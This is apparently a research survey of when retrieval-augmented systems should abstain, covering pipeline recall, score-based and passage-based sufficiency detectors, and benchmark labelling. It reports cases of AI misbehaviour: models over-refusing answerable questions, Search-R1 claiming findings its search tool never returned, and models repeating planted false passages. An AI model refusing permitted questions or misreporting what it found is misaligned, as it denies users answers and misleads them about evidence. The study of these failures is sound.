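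### The threshold, and how the losses multiply

The last place a relevant document can get lost is the gate, as with H. Price's eight-year sentence in Leung and colleagues' example. A fixed threshold makes sense only if a given score means the same thing for every question. An employee's question that uses the manual's phrasing may give the receipts chunk a score of 0.75, while a colleague's "can I bin my old taxi slips?" may give it 0.55. With a cutoff of 0.6, only the first employee gets an answer.

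The recall of the whole pipeline is the product of the recalls of its stages, provided that each stage's recall is measured on the relevant chunks that reached it. Suppose a set of test questions has 200 relevant chunks. The search returns 100 of them, a recall of 0.5. The gate passes 70 of those 100, a recall of 0.7. The user gets 70 of the 200, and

0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

A team that tests the gate only on search results will report a recall of 70%. That is correct for the gate, but overall recall is only 35%, because the search results contain only half of the relevant documents. Even a perfect gate would raise overall recall only to 50%. Losses also compound across stages, so five stages with a recall of 90% each would have an overall recall of 59%.

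The condition matters because the gate would often have rejected the chunks that the search misses. Suppose the team gives the gate all 200 relevant chunks, and it passes the same 70 plus 10 that the search missed. Its recall on this test is 80/200, or 0.4. Multiplying that by the search's recall of 0.5 gives 0.2, which is too low because it counts many of the same losses twice.

Retrieval is more likely to miss a needed passage when a question requires several. Bacellar's better pipeline had an average recall of about 81% on MuSiQue, but it retrieved every needed passage for only 60.5% of test questions. An operator who sees the 81% could easily overestimate how many questions the system has the evidence to answer.

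### Do the scores reveal a miss?

Researchers in information retrieval have long tried to predict whether a search succeeded without checking the results by hand, a task they call query performance prediction. The simplest predictor is the highest similarity score among the results, which is in effect what a threshold uses. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) note in *The Magnitude Mirage* that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems, filter documents by fixed similarity thresholds.

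Researchers tested how well the top score predicts whether a search succeeds, using 11 retrieval methods on 28 datasets. They counted a search as successful if it returned at least one relevant document. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen successful search a higher value than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On ordinary questions, where similarity of meaning is a good guide to relevance, the top score's AUROC reached about 0.75 with the best embedding models. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions require reasoning to see which documents are relevant, it was between 0.52 and 0.61 for every method. A document can be very close to the question in meaning and still fail one of its conditions, for example by describing the right event in the wrong year.

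The proposed remedy is to measure how spread out the scores are. Two searches can both have a top score of 0.85, but the other results may score nearly as high in one search and much lower in the other. The score gap, which is the top score minus the score of the last result in the list, separates these two cases. Other measures use the standard deviation of the scores, sometimes multiplied by the top score or divided by the average. For embedding models, replacing the top score with any of these measures raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.16 on ordinary questions, and the measures differed from each other by less than 0.02.

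Holdcroft and colleagues also checked how this affects answers. They had one language model answer 1,384 BRIGHT questions using the top five documents and another judge the answers. They then ranked the questions by confidence and measured accuracy on the most confident ones.

| Share of questions answered | Accuracy, ranked by top score | Accuracy, ranked by score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |
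| 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| 100% (no abstention) | 63.5% | 63.5% |

Refusing 90% of questions based on the top score improved accuracy by 2.3 points. The score gap did clearly better but still didn't reliably separate good searches from bad ones. Out of 1,000 questions, answering the most confident 500 would give 344 correct answers. The model gets 635 right when it answers everything, so it would have answered 291 of the 500 refused questions (58%) correctly.

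The score gap also has an obvious weakness. If the collection holds 25 good passages on a subject, they may all score about the same, and the list will look as flat as a failed search. And because one relevant document counts as success, neither measure had to detect an incomplete result such as the missing boots. (The labels also depend on the benchmark's relevance judgments, which are usually incomplete.)

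In some collections the similarity scores hardly vary. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) studied a system that drafts a report on a chest X-ray using reports on similar-looking X-rays. Across 100 test cases, the similarity of the best match was always between 0.860 and 0.979. They divided the cases into four groups, from least to most similar, and found that 80%, 80%, 60% and 84% of the drafts contained a false finding that also appeared in the retrieved reports. The similarity mostly reflected anatomy and how the picture was taken, so 24 of the 28 X-rays with no labelled disease brought back at least one report of disease.

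This is a small pilot with a general-purpose model, and it concerns harmful matches rather than missed ones. It still shows how a threshold can fail completely, because any cutoff in that range would discard good and bad matches alike. Filtering by agreement on the diagnosis worked much better, removing 61% of the unsupported findings from the retrieved reports without reducing their coverage of the true ones. But that filter used the correct diagnosis, which a working system does not have. When Idoko and colleagues replaced it with the model's first reading of the image, coverage of the true findings fell from 60% to 16%.

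Combining many features of the scores works better than using the top score alone. Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026), in *Your Retriever Already Knows*, trained a predictor on 24 features, including the gaps between scores, how fast the scores fall, and the length of the question. On 14,514 questions about page images from eight subject areas, it reached an AUROC of 0.856, against 0.593 for the top score alone. It took two milliseconds per question, while a language model that processed the pages took over six seconds and reached 0.649.

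That result is the best evidence that score lists contain useful information, but it depends on having a separate predictor for each subject area, trained on more than a thousand labelled questions. When Veselý and colleagues applied the method to an area it had not been trained on, the AUROC fell to 0.706. An organisation with a new archive and no labelled questions should expect a result closer to 0.706.

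Bacellar's predictor uses up to nine features, and its target is stricter, since every needed passage must be in the top five. On MuSiQue, answering only the more confident half of the questions reduced the share with incomplete evidence from 39.5% to 20.6%. Per 1,000 questions, the system would answer 500, of which 103 would lack a needed passage. Of the 500 it would refuse, 292 would lack a needed passage and 208 would have them all. The predictor flags incomplete searches, as its designer intended. But the benchmark's answers are all in the collection, so all 500 refusals would be false abstentions, and a user would be wrong to take any of them as evidence of absence.

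Bacellar also found that when a threshold was chosen to meet a target error rate on the tuning questions, the error rate on new questions exceeded the target in 56% to 67% of repeated trials. Geifman and El-Yaniv's selection method, which accounts for random variation in the sample, met the target at the stated confidence level, but the system answered fewer questions.

### Do the passages reveal it?

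A reader can often see that a passage about *Parasite* winning an award does not give the director's year of birth. In *Sufficient Context*, the study behind Rashtchian and Juan's article, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model make this judgement. The model decides whether the context is sufficient using only the question and the retrieved text, without the right answer. On 115 difficult examples labelled by people, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the labels 93% of the time.

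Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining whenever the rater finds the text insufficient, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some questions offered only two choices, so a guess could be right, and in other cases the model filled a gap from memory. The researchers instead combined the rating with the model's confidence, which raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10% for several models.

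Leaving the judgement to the model that writes the answer works badly. Chen and colleagues prompted 12 small and medium-sized models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. Some also refused questions with sufficient evidence, in one case 29.7% of them.

Their own detector, RINSE, runs before the answering model and adds up three signals. The first checks whether every part of the question has a match in the passages. The second checks whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer. For the third, a small language model reads the top passages together, and RINSE compares the model's internal state with the pattern that distinguished sufficient from insufficient evidence in training. This last signal is meant for questions like the one about *Parasite*, where no single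 passage is enough.

To test RINSE, Chen and colleagues built pairs of examples, one with sufficient evidence and one without. They created the insufficient example by removing a needed passage, replacing it with a related one, or keeping the passages and changing the question. RINSE ranked the sufficient example higher 83.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, using Joren and colleagues' instructions, scored 78.4%. The comparison slightly favors RINSE, because GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no answers and each tie counted as half a success. On pairs of real search results, the scores were closer, with RINSE at 81.3% and GPT-6 Luna at 80.0%.

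A gate must judge a single list against a fixed cutoff, which is harder than ranking two versions of the same example. Using RINSE as a gate for the 12 models reduced the average share of insufficient examples they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also reduced the share of sufficient examples they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%. With equal numbers of sufficient and insufficient examples, the gate prevented about 16 unsupported answers for every 10 supported ones it blocked. Whether that is a good trade depends on the penalties used in Chow's rule.

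Detectors that read the passages also have trouble with evidence that looks complete. Joren and colleagues count text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even a false one. A memory that the user has seen 27 species of bird is therefore sufficient for the question "How many species have I seen?", although the collection also holds the later figure of 32. The memory of the blazer would likewise seem to answer the question about clothes. EverMemOS has a built-in check of this kind. According to Deng and colleagues' error report, it accepted a plan to book campsites as evidence that the user had booked them. Nothing in the passages showed that newer information existed.

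### The same results from two collections

Even a perfect judge of the retrieved text could not distinguish a document the search missed from one that isn't in the collection. Suppose the receipts chunk is in the collection but ranks 40th, and the system looks only at the top ten. If we delete that chunk and ask the same question again, an exact vector search returns the same ten chunks with the same scores. Any gate that uses only the question, the chunks and their scores must therefore make the same decision both times, even though abstaining is correct only after the deletion.

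BM25 and a few of Veselý and colleagues' features are small exceptions. BM25 depends on how common each word is across the collection, and those features use average similarity to the whole collection. Deleting one chunk among thousands would hardly change either.

The studies did not try to distinguish a page that the search missed from a page that does not exist. Veselý and colleagues' label for failure covers both. Their best result on absences comes from 1,510 synthetic questions on Czech nuclear regulations, 500 of them about topics missing from the documents. A predictor that combined the scores with a language model's verdict detected those 500 with an AUROC of 0.954. But it was separating them from all the other questions, many of which had successful searches, so the result does not show that it can tell them apart from searches that missed an existing page. RINSE's label does not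 make the distinction either, because it depends only on the retrieved passages. Chen and colleagues suggest using such a signal to decide when a search service should fetch new pages from the web, but after a miss, the service would be searching the web for a page it already had.

A gate can't settle an individual case, but it might still estimate q on average. If the top ten chunks all concern expense rules, the company probably has a rule on receipts somewhere. If they concern unrelated subjects, it may well have none. On the day with 300 abstentions, half were misses and half were true absences. Suppose the chunks were all on topic in 80% of the misses but only 40% of the absences. The on-topic group would then contain 120 misses and 60 absences, giving a q of 0.67, compared with 0.25 for the remaining abstentions. With the costs used earlier, the librarian's search would be worthwhile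 only for the on-topic group.

These percentages are invented, and finding real ones requires a sample of abstentions that somebody has sorted into misses and absences. A sufficiency score does not replace that sorting. If the score is low for 90% of the misses and 90% of the absences, q is still 0.5 among the low-scoring abstentions. Experimenters can create absences by deleting passages, as Chandradevan and colleagues did when they tested when search agents should refuse. But after a deletion, the search results may still be full of related text. A finance archive would contain little related to a question about whale migration, so a predictor trained only on deletions might misjudge that kind of absence.

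The method of Taghavi and colleagues examines the documents rather than the search results. It can warn an operator that a set of contracts will be hard to find before anyone has asked about them, but it cannot show that a particular question needed one of those contracts. To show that, somebody has to search again using a different search method. If the second search finds a relevant sentence, it confirms that the first one missed it, but finding nothing is inconclusive because both searches may have missed the same sentence.

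## Does abstaining more mean missing more?

In principle, a stricter gate could add abstentions only on questions the collection can't answer. Users would then get fewer false answers and still receive everything the collection holds. Real systems fall short of this by very different amounts, depending on how well the system recognises unanswerable questions, whether the language model abstains when warned about them, and how common they are.

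### With a perfect trigger

Chandradevan and colleagues built a search tool that refused exactly when it should, which removed the problem of recognizing when to refuse. They gave it to seven search agents, language models that choose their own queries, read the results and can search again. Each agent could search an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages up to eight times per question. The agents were asked 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, where each question combines facts from two articles.

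The researchers made an unanswerable version of each question by deleting its supporting articles and any other passage containing the answer. They dropped questions whose answer still turned up in the next 50 results. Because they knew which questions were unanswerable, they could set the tool to refuse every search on those questions and none on the answerable ones. The agents were not told in advance that the tool might refuse.

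Three agents, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, abstained much more often when the tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information. On average, they abstained on 83.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 24.4% with the ordinary tool, and their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Haiku, however, still abstained on only 34.2% of the unanswerable Natural Questions. Accuracy on answerable questions stayed the same, but only because a perfect trigger never sends the message for those questions.

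The wording of the refusal made a large difference:

| What the tool returns on an unanswerable question | Average abstention, three agents |
|---|---|
| The usual passages | 24.4% |
| The usual passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A bare code for "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
| The code, the explanation and a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

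Warning the agents had little effect while they could still see the passages. When the system prompt told them to answer "unknown" if they lacked supporting evidence, but the tool was unchanged, abstention rose only to 32.3%.

The most effective wording has a drawback in a collection where searches sometimes fail. On the unanswerable HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-8B searched 4.1 times on average after the plain explanation, but 1.7 times after the version that suggested either trying another query or answering "unknown". It usually answered "unknown". This did no harm in the experiment, because there was nothing to find. But when a search misses a document that is in the collection, those extra searches would give the agent a chance to find it.

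Other agents largely ignored the refusals. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 went from abstaining on 1.4% of the unanswerable questions to 3.2%. They answered from memory instead, and were right on 39% of the questions without having seen a passage that contained the answer. They were wrong on about 43%. These two responded better to the system prompt, which raised their abstention to 17.3%. (The older Sonnet 4.6 complied somewhat more on HotpotQA, where its abstention rose from 9% to 21%.)

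Search-R1, a small model whose training rewarded only answers that matched the reference, abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions and got about 94% wrong. In 72% of those wrong answers, its reasoning described a finding that the search tool had never returned. For example, after the tool refused four times in a row, the model wrote that it had "found out" who Laertes' father was. So an operator who adds a gate to a search tool can't assume that the model using it will abstain.

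### What realistic triggers catch

A working tool has to guess from the returned passages whether the index holds an answer. Chandradevan and colleagues tested several ways of guessing. One used 14 statistics of the keyword-search scores. Another used a reranker and refused if even the best passage scored too low. For both, the researchers set the threshold on separate questions so that the tool would refuse at most 5% of the answerable ones, and they also tried the reranker with a limit of 10%. The last method had a language model judge each passage, with no such limit. These are the results with Qwen3-8B as the agent, where "refused" means that the tool refused at least one search:

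| Trigger | Unanswerable questions refused (Natural Questions / HotpotQA) | Answerable questions refused (Natural Questions / HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Score statistics, 5% limit | 16% / 37% | 5% / 7% |
| Reranker, 5% limit | 26% / 39% | 4% / 6% |
| Reranker, 10% limit | 46% / 61% | 8% / 11% |
| Language-model judge | 61% / 71% | 28% / 34% |

(The text of the paper gives the judge's last figure as 36%, while its detailed results give 34.3%.)

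The judge looks like the best of these if unanswerable questions are as common as answerable ones, as they were in the experiment. Unanswerable questions are probably less common in most collections that people choose to search. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable. At the judge's rates for Natural Questions, the tool correctly refuses 61 of those 100 and wrongly refuses 252 (28%) of the other 900, so about 81% of its refusals are wrong.

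In general, let u be the share of questions that are unanswerable, r the share of those that the tool refuses, and f the share of answerable questions that it refuses. Then

share of refusals that are false = (1 − u)f ÷ [(1 − u)f + ur].

Half of a system's refusals are false when u = f/(f + r), where u is the share of questions that are unanswerable, f is the share of answerable questions the system refuses, and r is the share of unanswerable questions it refuses. For the judge, this break-even point is 0.28/0.89, or about 31%, so most of its refusals are false when fewer than 31% of questions are unanswerable. For the reranker with the 5% limit, the break-even point is about 13%. If 100 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the reranker would make 26 correct refusals and 36 false ones. That is far fewer false refusals than the judge would make, but the reranker would fail to refuse the other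 74 unanswerable questions.

The agent would have got many of the 252 falsely refused questions wrong anyway, so fewer than 252 correct answers were lost. Qwen3-8B's share of correct answers on the answerable Natural Questions fell from 31.5% with the ordinary tool to 30.4% with the judge, a net loss of about 10 correct answers in 900. The loss can be much larger for an agent that was doing well. On HotpotQA, Haiku's share of correct answers fell from 54.0% to 45.3%, a loss of about 78 in 900.

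In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models passages that contained the answer, then added an instruction to abstain if the context was insufficient. The instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions. Of those answers, 54% had been wrong and 46% right.

A refusal that replaces a wrong answer is an improvement, but it is still a false abstention. Chandradevan and colleagues counted a question as answerable if a passage with the answer ranked in the top 20, but the tool showed the agent only five passages, so the agent may have refused without seeing the one it needed.

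### Three commercial products

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* makes a similar comparison of commercial products. Its researchers collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions and uploaded the same 1,000 documents to RAG products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. When they checked the documents, they found that 18 did not contain the answer they were meant to supply. They kept those 18 questions as "canaries", which a system restricted to its documents should decline to answer. The other 982 were answerable. They put all 1,000 questions to each product three times.

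When the products did answer, they were about equally accurate, at 97.0% to 98.0%. They differed much more in how often they abstained:

| Product | Abstained | Correct, of all questions | Canaries answered (54 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 0.2% | 96.8% | 53 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 94.8% | 12 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 11.1% | 86.6% | 9 |

Most of CustomGPT.ai's abstentions were false. Each run of 1,000 questions included only 18 canaries, which its documents could not answer, but it abstained about 111 times. Even if it had abstained on every canary, about 93 of those abstentions (84%) would have been on answerable questions. Over the three runs, it abstained 45 times on canaries and 289 times on answerable questions, so about 87% of its abstentions were false.

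That percentage depends as much on the mix of questions as on the product, because so few of them were unanswerable. CustomGPT.ai declined 83% of the canary trials and 9.8% of the answerable ones. If 30% of the questions had been unanswerable, the same rates would give 250 correct abstentions and 69 false ones per 1,000 questions, so only 22% of abstentions would be false. The 9.8% is the better figure for comparing products, since it doesn't depend on the mix.

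By that measure, OpenAI's product did much better. It declined 42 canary trials, nearly as many as CustomGPT.ai's 45, but only about 2% of the answerable questions, going by its overall abstention rate. CustomGPT.ai's extra abstentions therefore gave almost no added protection on the canaries. With only 18 canaries, the small difference on those questions could easily be chance, but the gap on the answerable questions is far too large to be.

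All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, but they graded the answers blind and published their logs, and their own product did not rank first. The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI's and Google's products had explicit instructions to decline when the documents lacked an answer. CustomGPT.ai's product was the most cautious of the three even though it had no such instruction.

The affiliation matters most in the paper's description of the false abstentions. The product returned no citations in 258 of the 289 cases, and the paper treats abstaining after an empty search as correct handling that reduces "accuracy but not trust". But a user who later found the document in the collection might trust the product less.

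The paper's scoring suggests roughly how large the penalty for a false answer must be before this much caution improves a product's score. It follows the exam-style scheme described earlier, except that any answer to a canary also incurs the wrong-answer penalty. OpenAI's product leads at every penalty tested, from 1 to 9 points. CustomGPT.ai's is behind Google's at 4 points and ahead at 9, with an interpolated crossover at about 5.6. Below that penalty, Google's product, which answers nearly everything, scores better than CustomGPT.ai's, which abstains on one question in nine.

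### Abstaining with the evidence at hand

Models sometimes abstain even when they have enough evidence to answer, so not all false abstentions come from the search. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) skipped retrieval and gave 15 language models the evidence directly, mixed with similar but irrelevant passages. Its questions concern invented companies and products, so the models could not answer from memory. The models abstained on between 2.8% and 25.9% of the questions they had enough evidence to answer, averaged over the Japanese and English versions of the test. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate, abstaining on 14.8% of these questions in Japanese and 37.0% in English.

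Claude Sonnet 4 also scored highest on the questions where abstaining was correct, with 95.0% in Japanese and 96.7% in English. Its results fit a trade-off, but those of other models do not. Llama-3.1-8B had the second-highest rate of false abstention, 21.3%, and the lowest score for correct abstention in Japanese, 60.0%. Itai and colleagues suggest that weaker models abstain when they can't work out an answer that the evidence supports. GPT-5 averaged above 90% for correct abstention and falsely abstained on only 6.5% of answerable questions. The test has just 54 answerable questions in each language, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking matters less than the finding that correct and false abstention can vary separately.

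Models had particular trouble with large tables. The researchers split the tables into chunks and shuffled the order, as a real pipeline might. Nearly all the models failed to extract the data, and often abstained, even though every chunk repeated the header. A model could likewise fail to extract the row about receipts in the finance manual, even if the search found it.

Irrelevant passages can also stop a model from answering a question it could answer without any documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines questions that a model usually answers correctly from memory. Qwen-2.5-7B refused none of these without documents, but refused 35.5% when given ten irrelevant ones. Replacing one of the ten with a relevant passage brought the refusal rate back to zero.

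Whether those refusals are mistakes depends on the system's purpose. A company that wants answers only from its own documents would welcome them. But a common remedy for hallucination, training the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had previously got wrong, made the problem worse. When all ten documents were irrelevant, the trained model refused 67.8% of the questions it should have been able to answer. When one document was relevant, it refused 6.6%, although it had refused none before this training. Training with relevant passages in the examples eliminated these refusals, but the model then never abstained at all.

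### The price of extra caution

Measuring how much more a system misses as it becomes more cautious requires varying its caution while keeping the rest of the system the same. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, did this by training a search agent with different rewards for refusing. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer 0. In one version, a refusal earned a fixed amount. In another, a refusal earned more on questions the agent had seldom answered correctly before, and less whenever the agent refused more often than expected. A single setting controlled how strongly this adaptive reward favoured refusing.

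The results are per 1,000 questions, averaged over three benchmarks whose questions require several facts from Wikipedia. The numbers of wrong answers follow from the other two columns.

| Reward for refusing | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 12 | 436 |
| Adaptive, mild | 545 | 125 | 330 |
| Adaptive, the researchers' preferred setting | 529 | 192 | 279 |
| Adaptive, strong | 458 | 383 | 159 |
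| Fixed at 0.8 | 426 | 441 | 133 |

Moving from no reward to the mild adaptive one removed 106 wrong answers and only 7 right ones. Moving on to the fixed reward removed another 197 wrong answers, but also 119 right ones. An agent that can rank its own answers at all gives up its worst guesses first, so later refusals include more and more right answers.

Whether the later refusals are worth having depends on how heavily a missed answer is penalized. In the receipts example, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for an abstention, plus another 0.5 if the company did have a rule. At 0.1 per abstention, moving from the mild reward to the fixed one reduces the total penalty by 197 × 0.9 − 119 × 0.1, or about 165 per 1,000 questions. But the agent searched Wikipedia, which should contain the answers to all these questions, so the full 0.6 applies to each abstention. The reduction is then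 197 × 0.4 − 119 × 0.6, or about 7. An operator who ignored missed answers would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of the stricter setting.

The fixed reward also failed when Zhang and colleagues trained the agent without first using examples to teach it to search. A reward of just 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9% of the questions, because refusing is easier to learn than searching.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, found a similar drawback in models that other researchers had trained to abstain. Their benchmark has 700 answerable questions about the video game Minecraft and 300 unanswerable ones about features that the game's wiki first described after the searchable collection's cut-off date. One of the trained models, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6%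 of the answerable ones. The other systems in the study averaged 65.7% on the answerable questions it declined, so most of these were not especially hard.

A strict prompt had much the same effect. Thakur and colleagues gave several models a single retrieved passage and an instruction, taken from an earlier benchmark, to answer only from that passage. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions and 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. When the prompt also allowed them to use their own knowledge, they declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. For more than half of the answerable questions, the search had not returned the passage the question was based on, so a model that followed the strict instruction had to decline many of them.

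### Can a system abstain more without missing more?

Better evidence can lead models to abstain on more unanswerable questions while attempting more answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues compared 27 models in 40 configurations, testing some models both with and without extended reasoning. Without retrieval, the configurations abstained on an average of 17.1% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 90.6% of the answerable ones. With five retrieved passages, these averages rose to 56.4% and 97.3%. Both rates rose in 33 of the 40 configurations.

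Choosing a better model can also help. With retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. Gemma 4 31B abstained on 83.3% and attempted 95.7%. Per 100 questions of each kind, Gemini would abstain correctly about 4 more times than Gemma and falsely about 17 more times. In one false abstention, a player asked which mob (the game's word for a creature) would make a cave spider run away. Gemini replied that the context did not contain the answer, although the top passage stated that cave spiders are scared of armadillos.

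When the models could request up to two further rounds of retrieval, their average rate of correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. This complicates the earlier argument for a second search. The calculation in the receipts example assumed that the system would abstain if the second search failed, but these models often found something loosely related and answered from that. For instance, GPT-OSS 120B first abstained correctly on a question about the Sulfur Cube, a new creature. After further searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube and treated the two as the same.

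Repeated searching had little to gain in this test because the first search had already found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions. A second search has more to gain where the first often misses. The result still shows that the system needs to judge new passages as strictly as the old ones.

### False answers from cautious systems

A model can also turn missing evidence into a false claim that something doesn't exist. The Minecraft benchmark includes a question about copper horse armor, which entered the game after the cut-off. Qwen3 32B replied that the armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and so gave no protection. With retrieval, such denials made up 13.8% of all responses to the unanswerable questions. A denial is worse than "I don't know" because it presents a gap in the documents as a fact about the world. Thakur and colleagues rightly do not count denials as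 abstentions, but a looser test might.

Models that abstain when evidence is missing can still be misled by evidence that is wrong. Setiawan tested the same questions with different sets of passages. In one set, no passage contained the answer. In another, an edited passage supported a false answer. For example, a text about the singer Tami Lynn was changed to name Anne Archer instead. Told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the three small models answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing. When the edited passage was present, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Like the sufficiency checks described earlier, the instruction covers only whether the passages contain an answer, and the edited passage contains one.

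Setiawan also tried a check for conflicts. The model answered each question a second time without any documents, and the system abstained if a confident answer from memory disagreed with the answer from the passages. With this check, the share of misleading cases answered fell from 41.6% to 13.3%, but the system also withheld about half of the answers that the models had got right with good passages. In a less strict version, a second model checked whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. This let through about as many misleading cases (14.0%) and withheld 31% of the right answers. Both checks rely on a small model's memory, which would contain very little about a company's private documents.

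## Do benchmarks count a missed document as an error?

The studies of Minecraft questions and of commercial products could distinguish false abstentions from correct ones because the researchers knew which questions their collections could answer. Other evaluations do not distinguish them. If a search misses a document and the model replies "I don't know", the evaluator may record a success or a neutral zero. Sometimes the benchmark's labels are too incomplete to show which relevant documents the search found or missed.

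### Two thirds of a success rate

Von Däniken and colleagues' RAT model, introduced earlier, is a clear case because its definitions are explicit. R stands for retrieval success, A for abstention and T for a correct answer. Von Däniken and colleagues write the probability of each combination as

P(R, A, T) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(T | A, R),

which follows the order of events. "Generator success" is their name for the good behavior described earlier: abstaining after a failed retrieval, or answering correctly after a successful one.

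Take their results for Natural Questions with vector search and the model Qwen3.5 9B. The search put the right paragraph in its top five for 34.7% of questions. The model abstained on 51.3% of the failures and 6.0% of the successes. When it did answer, it was right 49.4% of the time with the paragraph and 25.6% without it. Per 1,000 questions, that gives:

| | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
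| Paragraph retrieved | 21 | 161 | 165 | 347 |
| Paragraph missed | 335 | 81 | 237 | 653 |

(The "wrong" column is probably too high, because an answer had to match the reference exactly, down to articles and capital letters.)

Generator success is 161 + 335 = 496, or 49.6%. The 335 abstentions after a retrieval miss make up two thirds of these successes and about 94% of all abstentions. The collection holds the relevant paragraph for every question, so the information was not truly absent in any of these 335 cases. The 81 right answers after a miss count as failures because the model should have abstained.

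A worse search can raise this score. In the example, the generator succeeds 51.3% of the time when retrieval fails, but only 46.4% (0.940 × 0.494) when it succeeds, because abstaining is easier than answering correctly. When von Däniken and colleagues used keyword search instead, it found the paragraph for only 24.4% of questions. Generator success rose from 49.6% to 53.1%, while the share of questions answered correctly fell from 24.3% to 21.5%. But on FEVER, where the model only has to say whether a claim is supported or refuted, Qwen3.5's generator success was lowest with the search that failed most often.

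The researchers wanted to judge the language model apart from the search, and the definition works well for that purpose. With vector search on Natural Questions, the three models gave almost the same share of right answers, between 23.9% and 24.3%, but their generator success ranged from 16.4% to 49.6%. Apertus 8B, which scored lowest, abstained after only 3.9% of misses and so gave far more unsupported answers. Someone choosing a language model would want to know that. Von Däniken and colleagues also report retrieval success and correct answers next to generator success. Generator success is misleading only when someone quotes it alone as a score for the whole system.

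A "failed" retrieval may also have returned something useful. HotpotQA questions need two paragraphs, and for 47% to 56% of them the search returned exactly one. With vector search, Qwen3.5 abstained on 81% of the questions when it had neither paragraph and on 37% when it had one. Natural Questions has only one labelled paragraph per question in this setup, so partial retrieval can't occur there, but an unlabelled paragraph may contain the same answer. The model may therefore have had enough evidence in some of the 335 abstentions, and some of the 81 "unsupported" right answers may have had support.

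### Why relevance judgments are incomplete

The standard test of a search engine uses a fixed collection of documents, a set of questions and a list of the relevant documents for each question. *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) describes the test's basic assumption, that people have judged every document for every question. This holds only for small collections. The typical collection at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, had 50 questions and about 800,000 documents, or 40 million pairs to judge. Assessors judged between 1,000 and 2,000 documents per question, at most 0.25% of the pairs.

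The organisers chose those documents by pooling, in which people judge all the top-ranked documents from many different search systems. A random sample would be fairer to unusual documents, but *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) explains that it would be nearly useless, because relevant documents are so rare that a sample small enough to judge would probably contain none. Most measures then treat every document outside the pool as not relevant.

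Pooling works fairly well for comparing search systems, its original purpose. In *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Zobel (1998) found that TREC's comparisons of systems appeared reliable but its recall figures were too high, because the pools had probably missed many relevant documents. Suppose a system returns 60 of the 80 documents known to be relevant, a recall of 75%. If the collection holds 40 more relevant documents that nobody judged, and the system returned 10 of them, its true recall is 70/120, or 58%.

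Buckley and Voorhees deleted random portions of the relevance judgments for three TREC collections, leaving as little as 1%, and checked whether each measure still ranked the systems in the same order. Standard measures failed this test once most of the judgments were gone. A new measure, bpref, preserved the order better because it ignores unjudged documents and only checks whether relevant documents rank above those that people had judged irrelevant. It kept nearly the same ranking with half of the judgments left in the noisiest collection and a quarter left in another.

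Random deletion is a mild test because it treats all systems alike. A new kind of search engine may return relevant documents that none of the pooled systems found, and Buckley and Voorhees left open whether bpref would be fair to it. Later evidence is mixed. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) found that one of the old TREC collections still scored neural search methods fairly. For *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024), people judged the previously unjudged documents that several modern systems had ranked near the top for debate questions, and over 78% were relevant. Even with these judgments added, keyword search still beat all the neural methods.

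A benchmark can rank search engines correctly even when most of its "irrelevant" labels for newly retrieved documents are wrong. This is less reassuring for scoring abstention, because an evaluator can't skip unjudged documents as bpref does. To decide whether a model was right to abstain, the evaluator has to know whether the model's passages contain the answer.

### Better search, worse labels

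Checking by hand whether every set of search results contains the answer would take too long, so evaluators use the benchmark's relevance judgments as a shortcut. If a set includes none of the documents the benchmark lists as relevant, called "gold" documents, the evaluator treats the set as insufficient and counts an abstention as correct. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, measured how often this shortcut is right.

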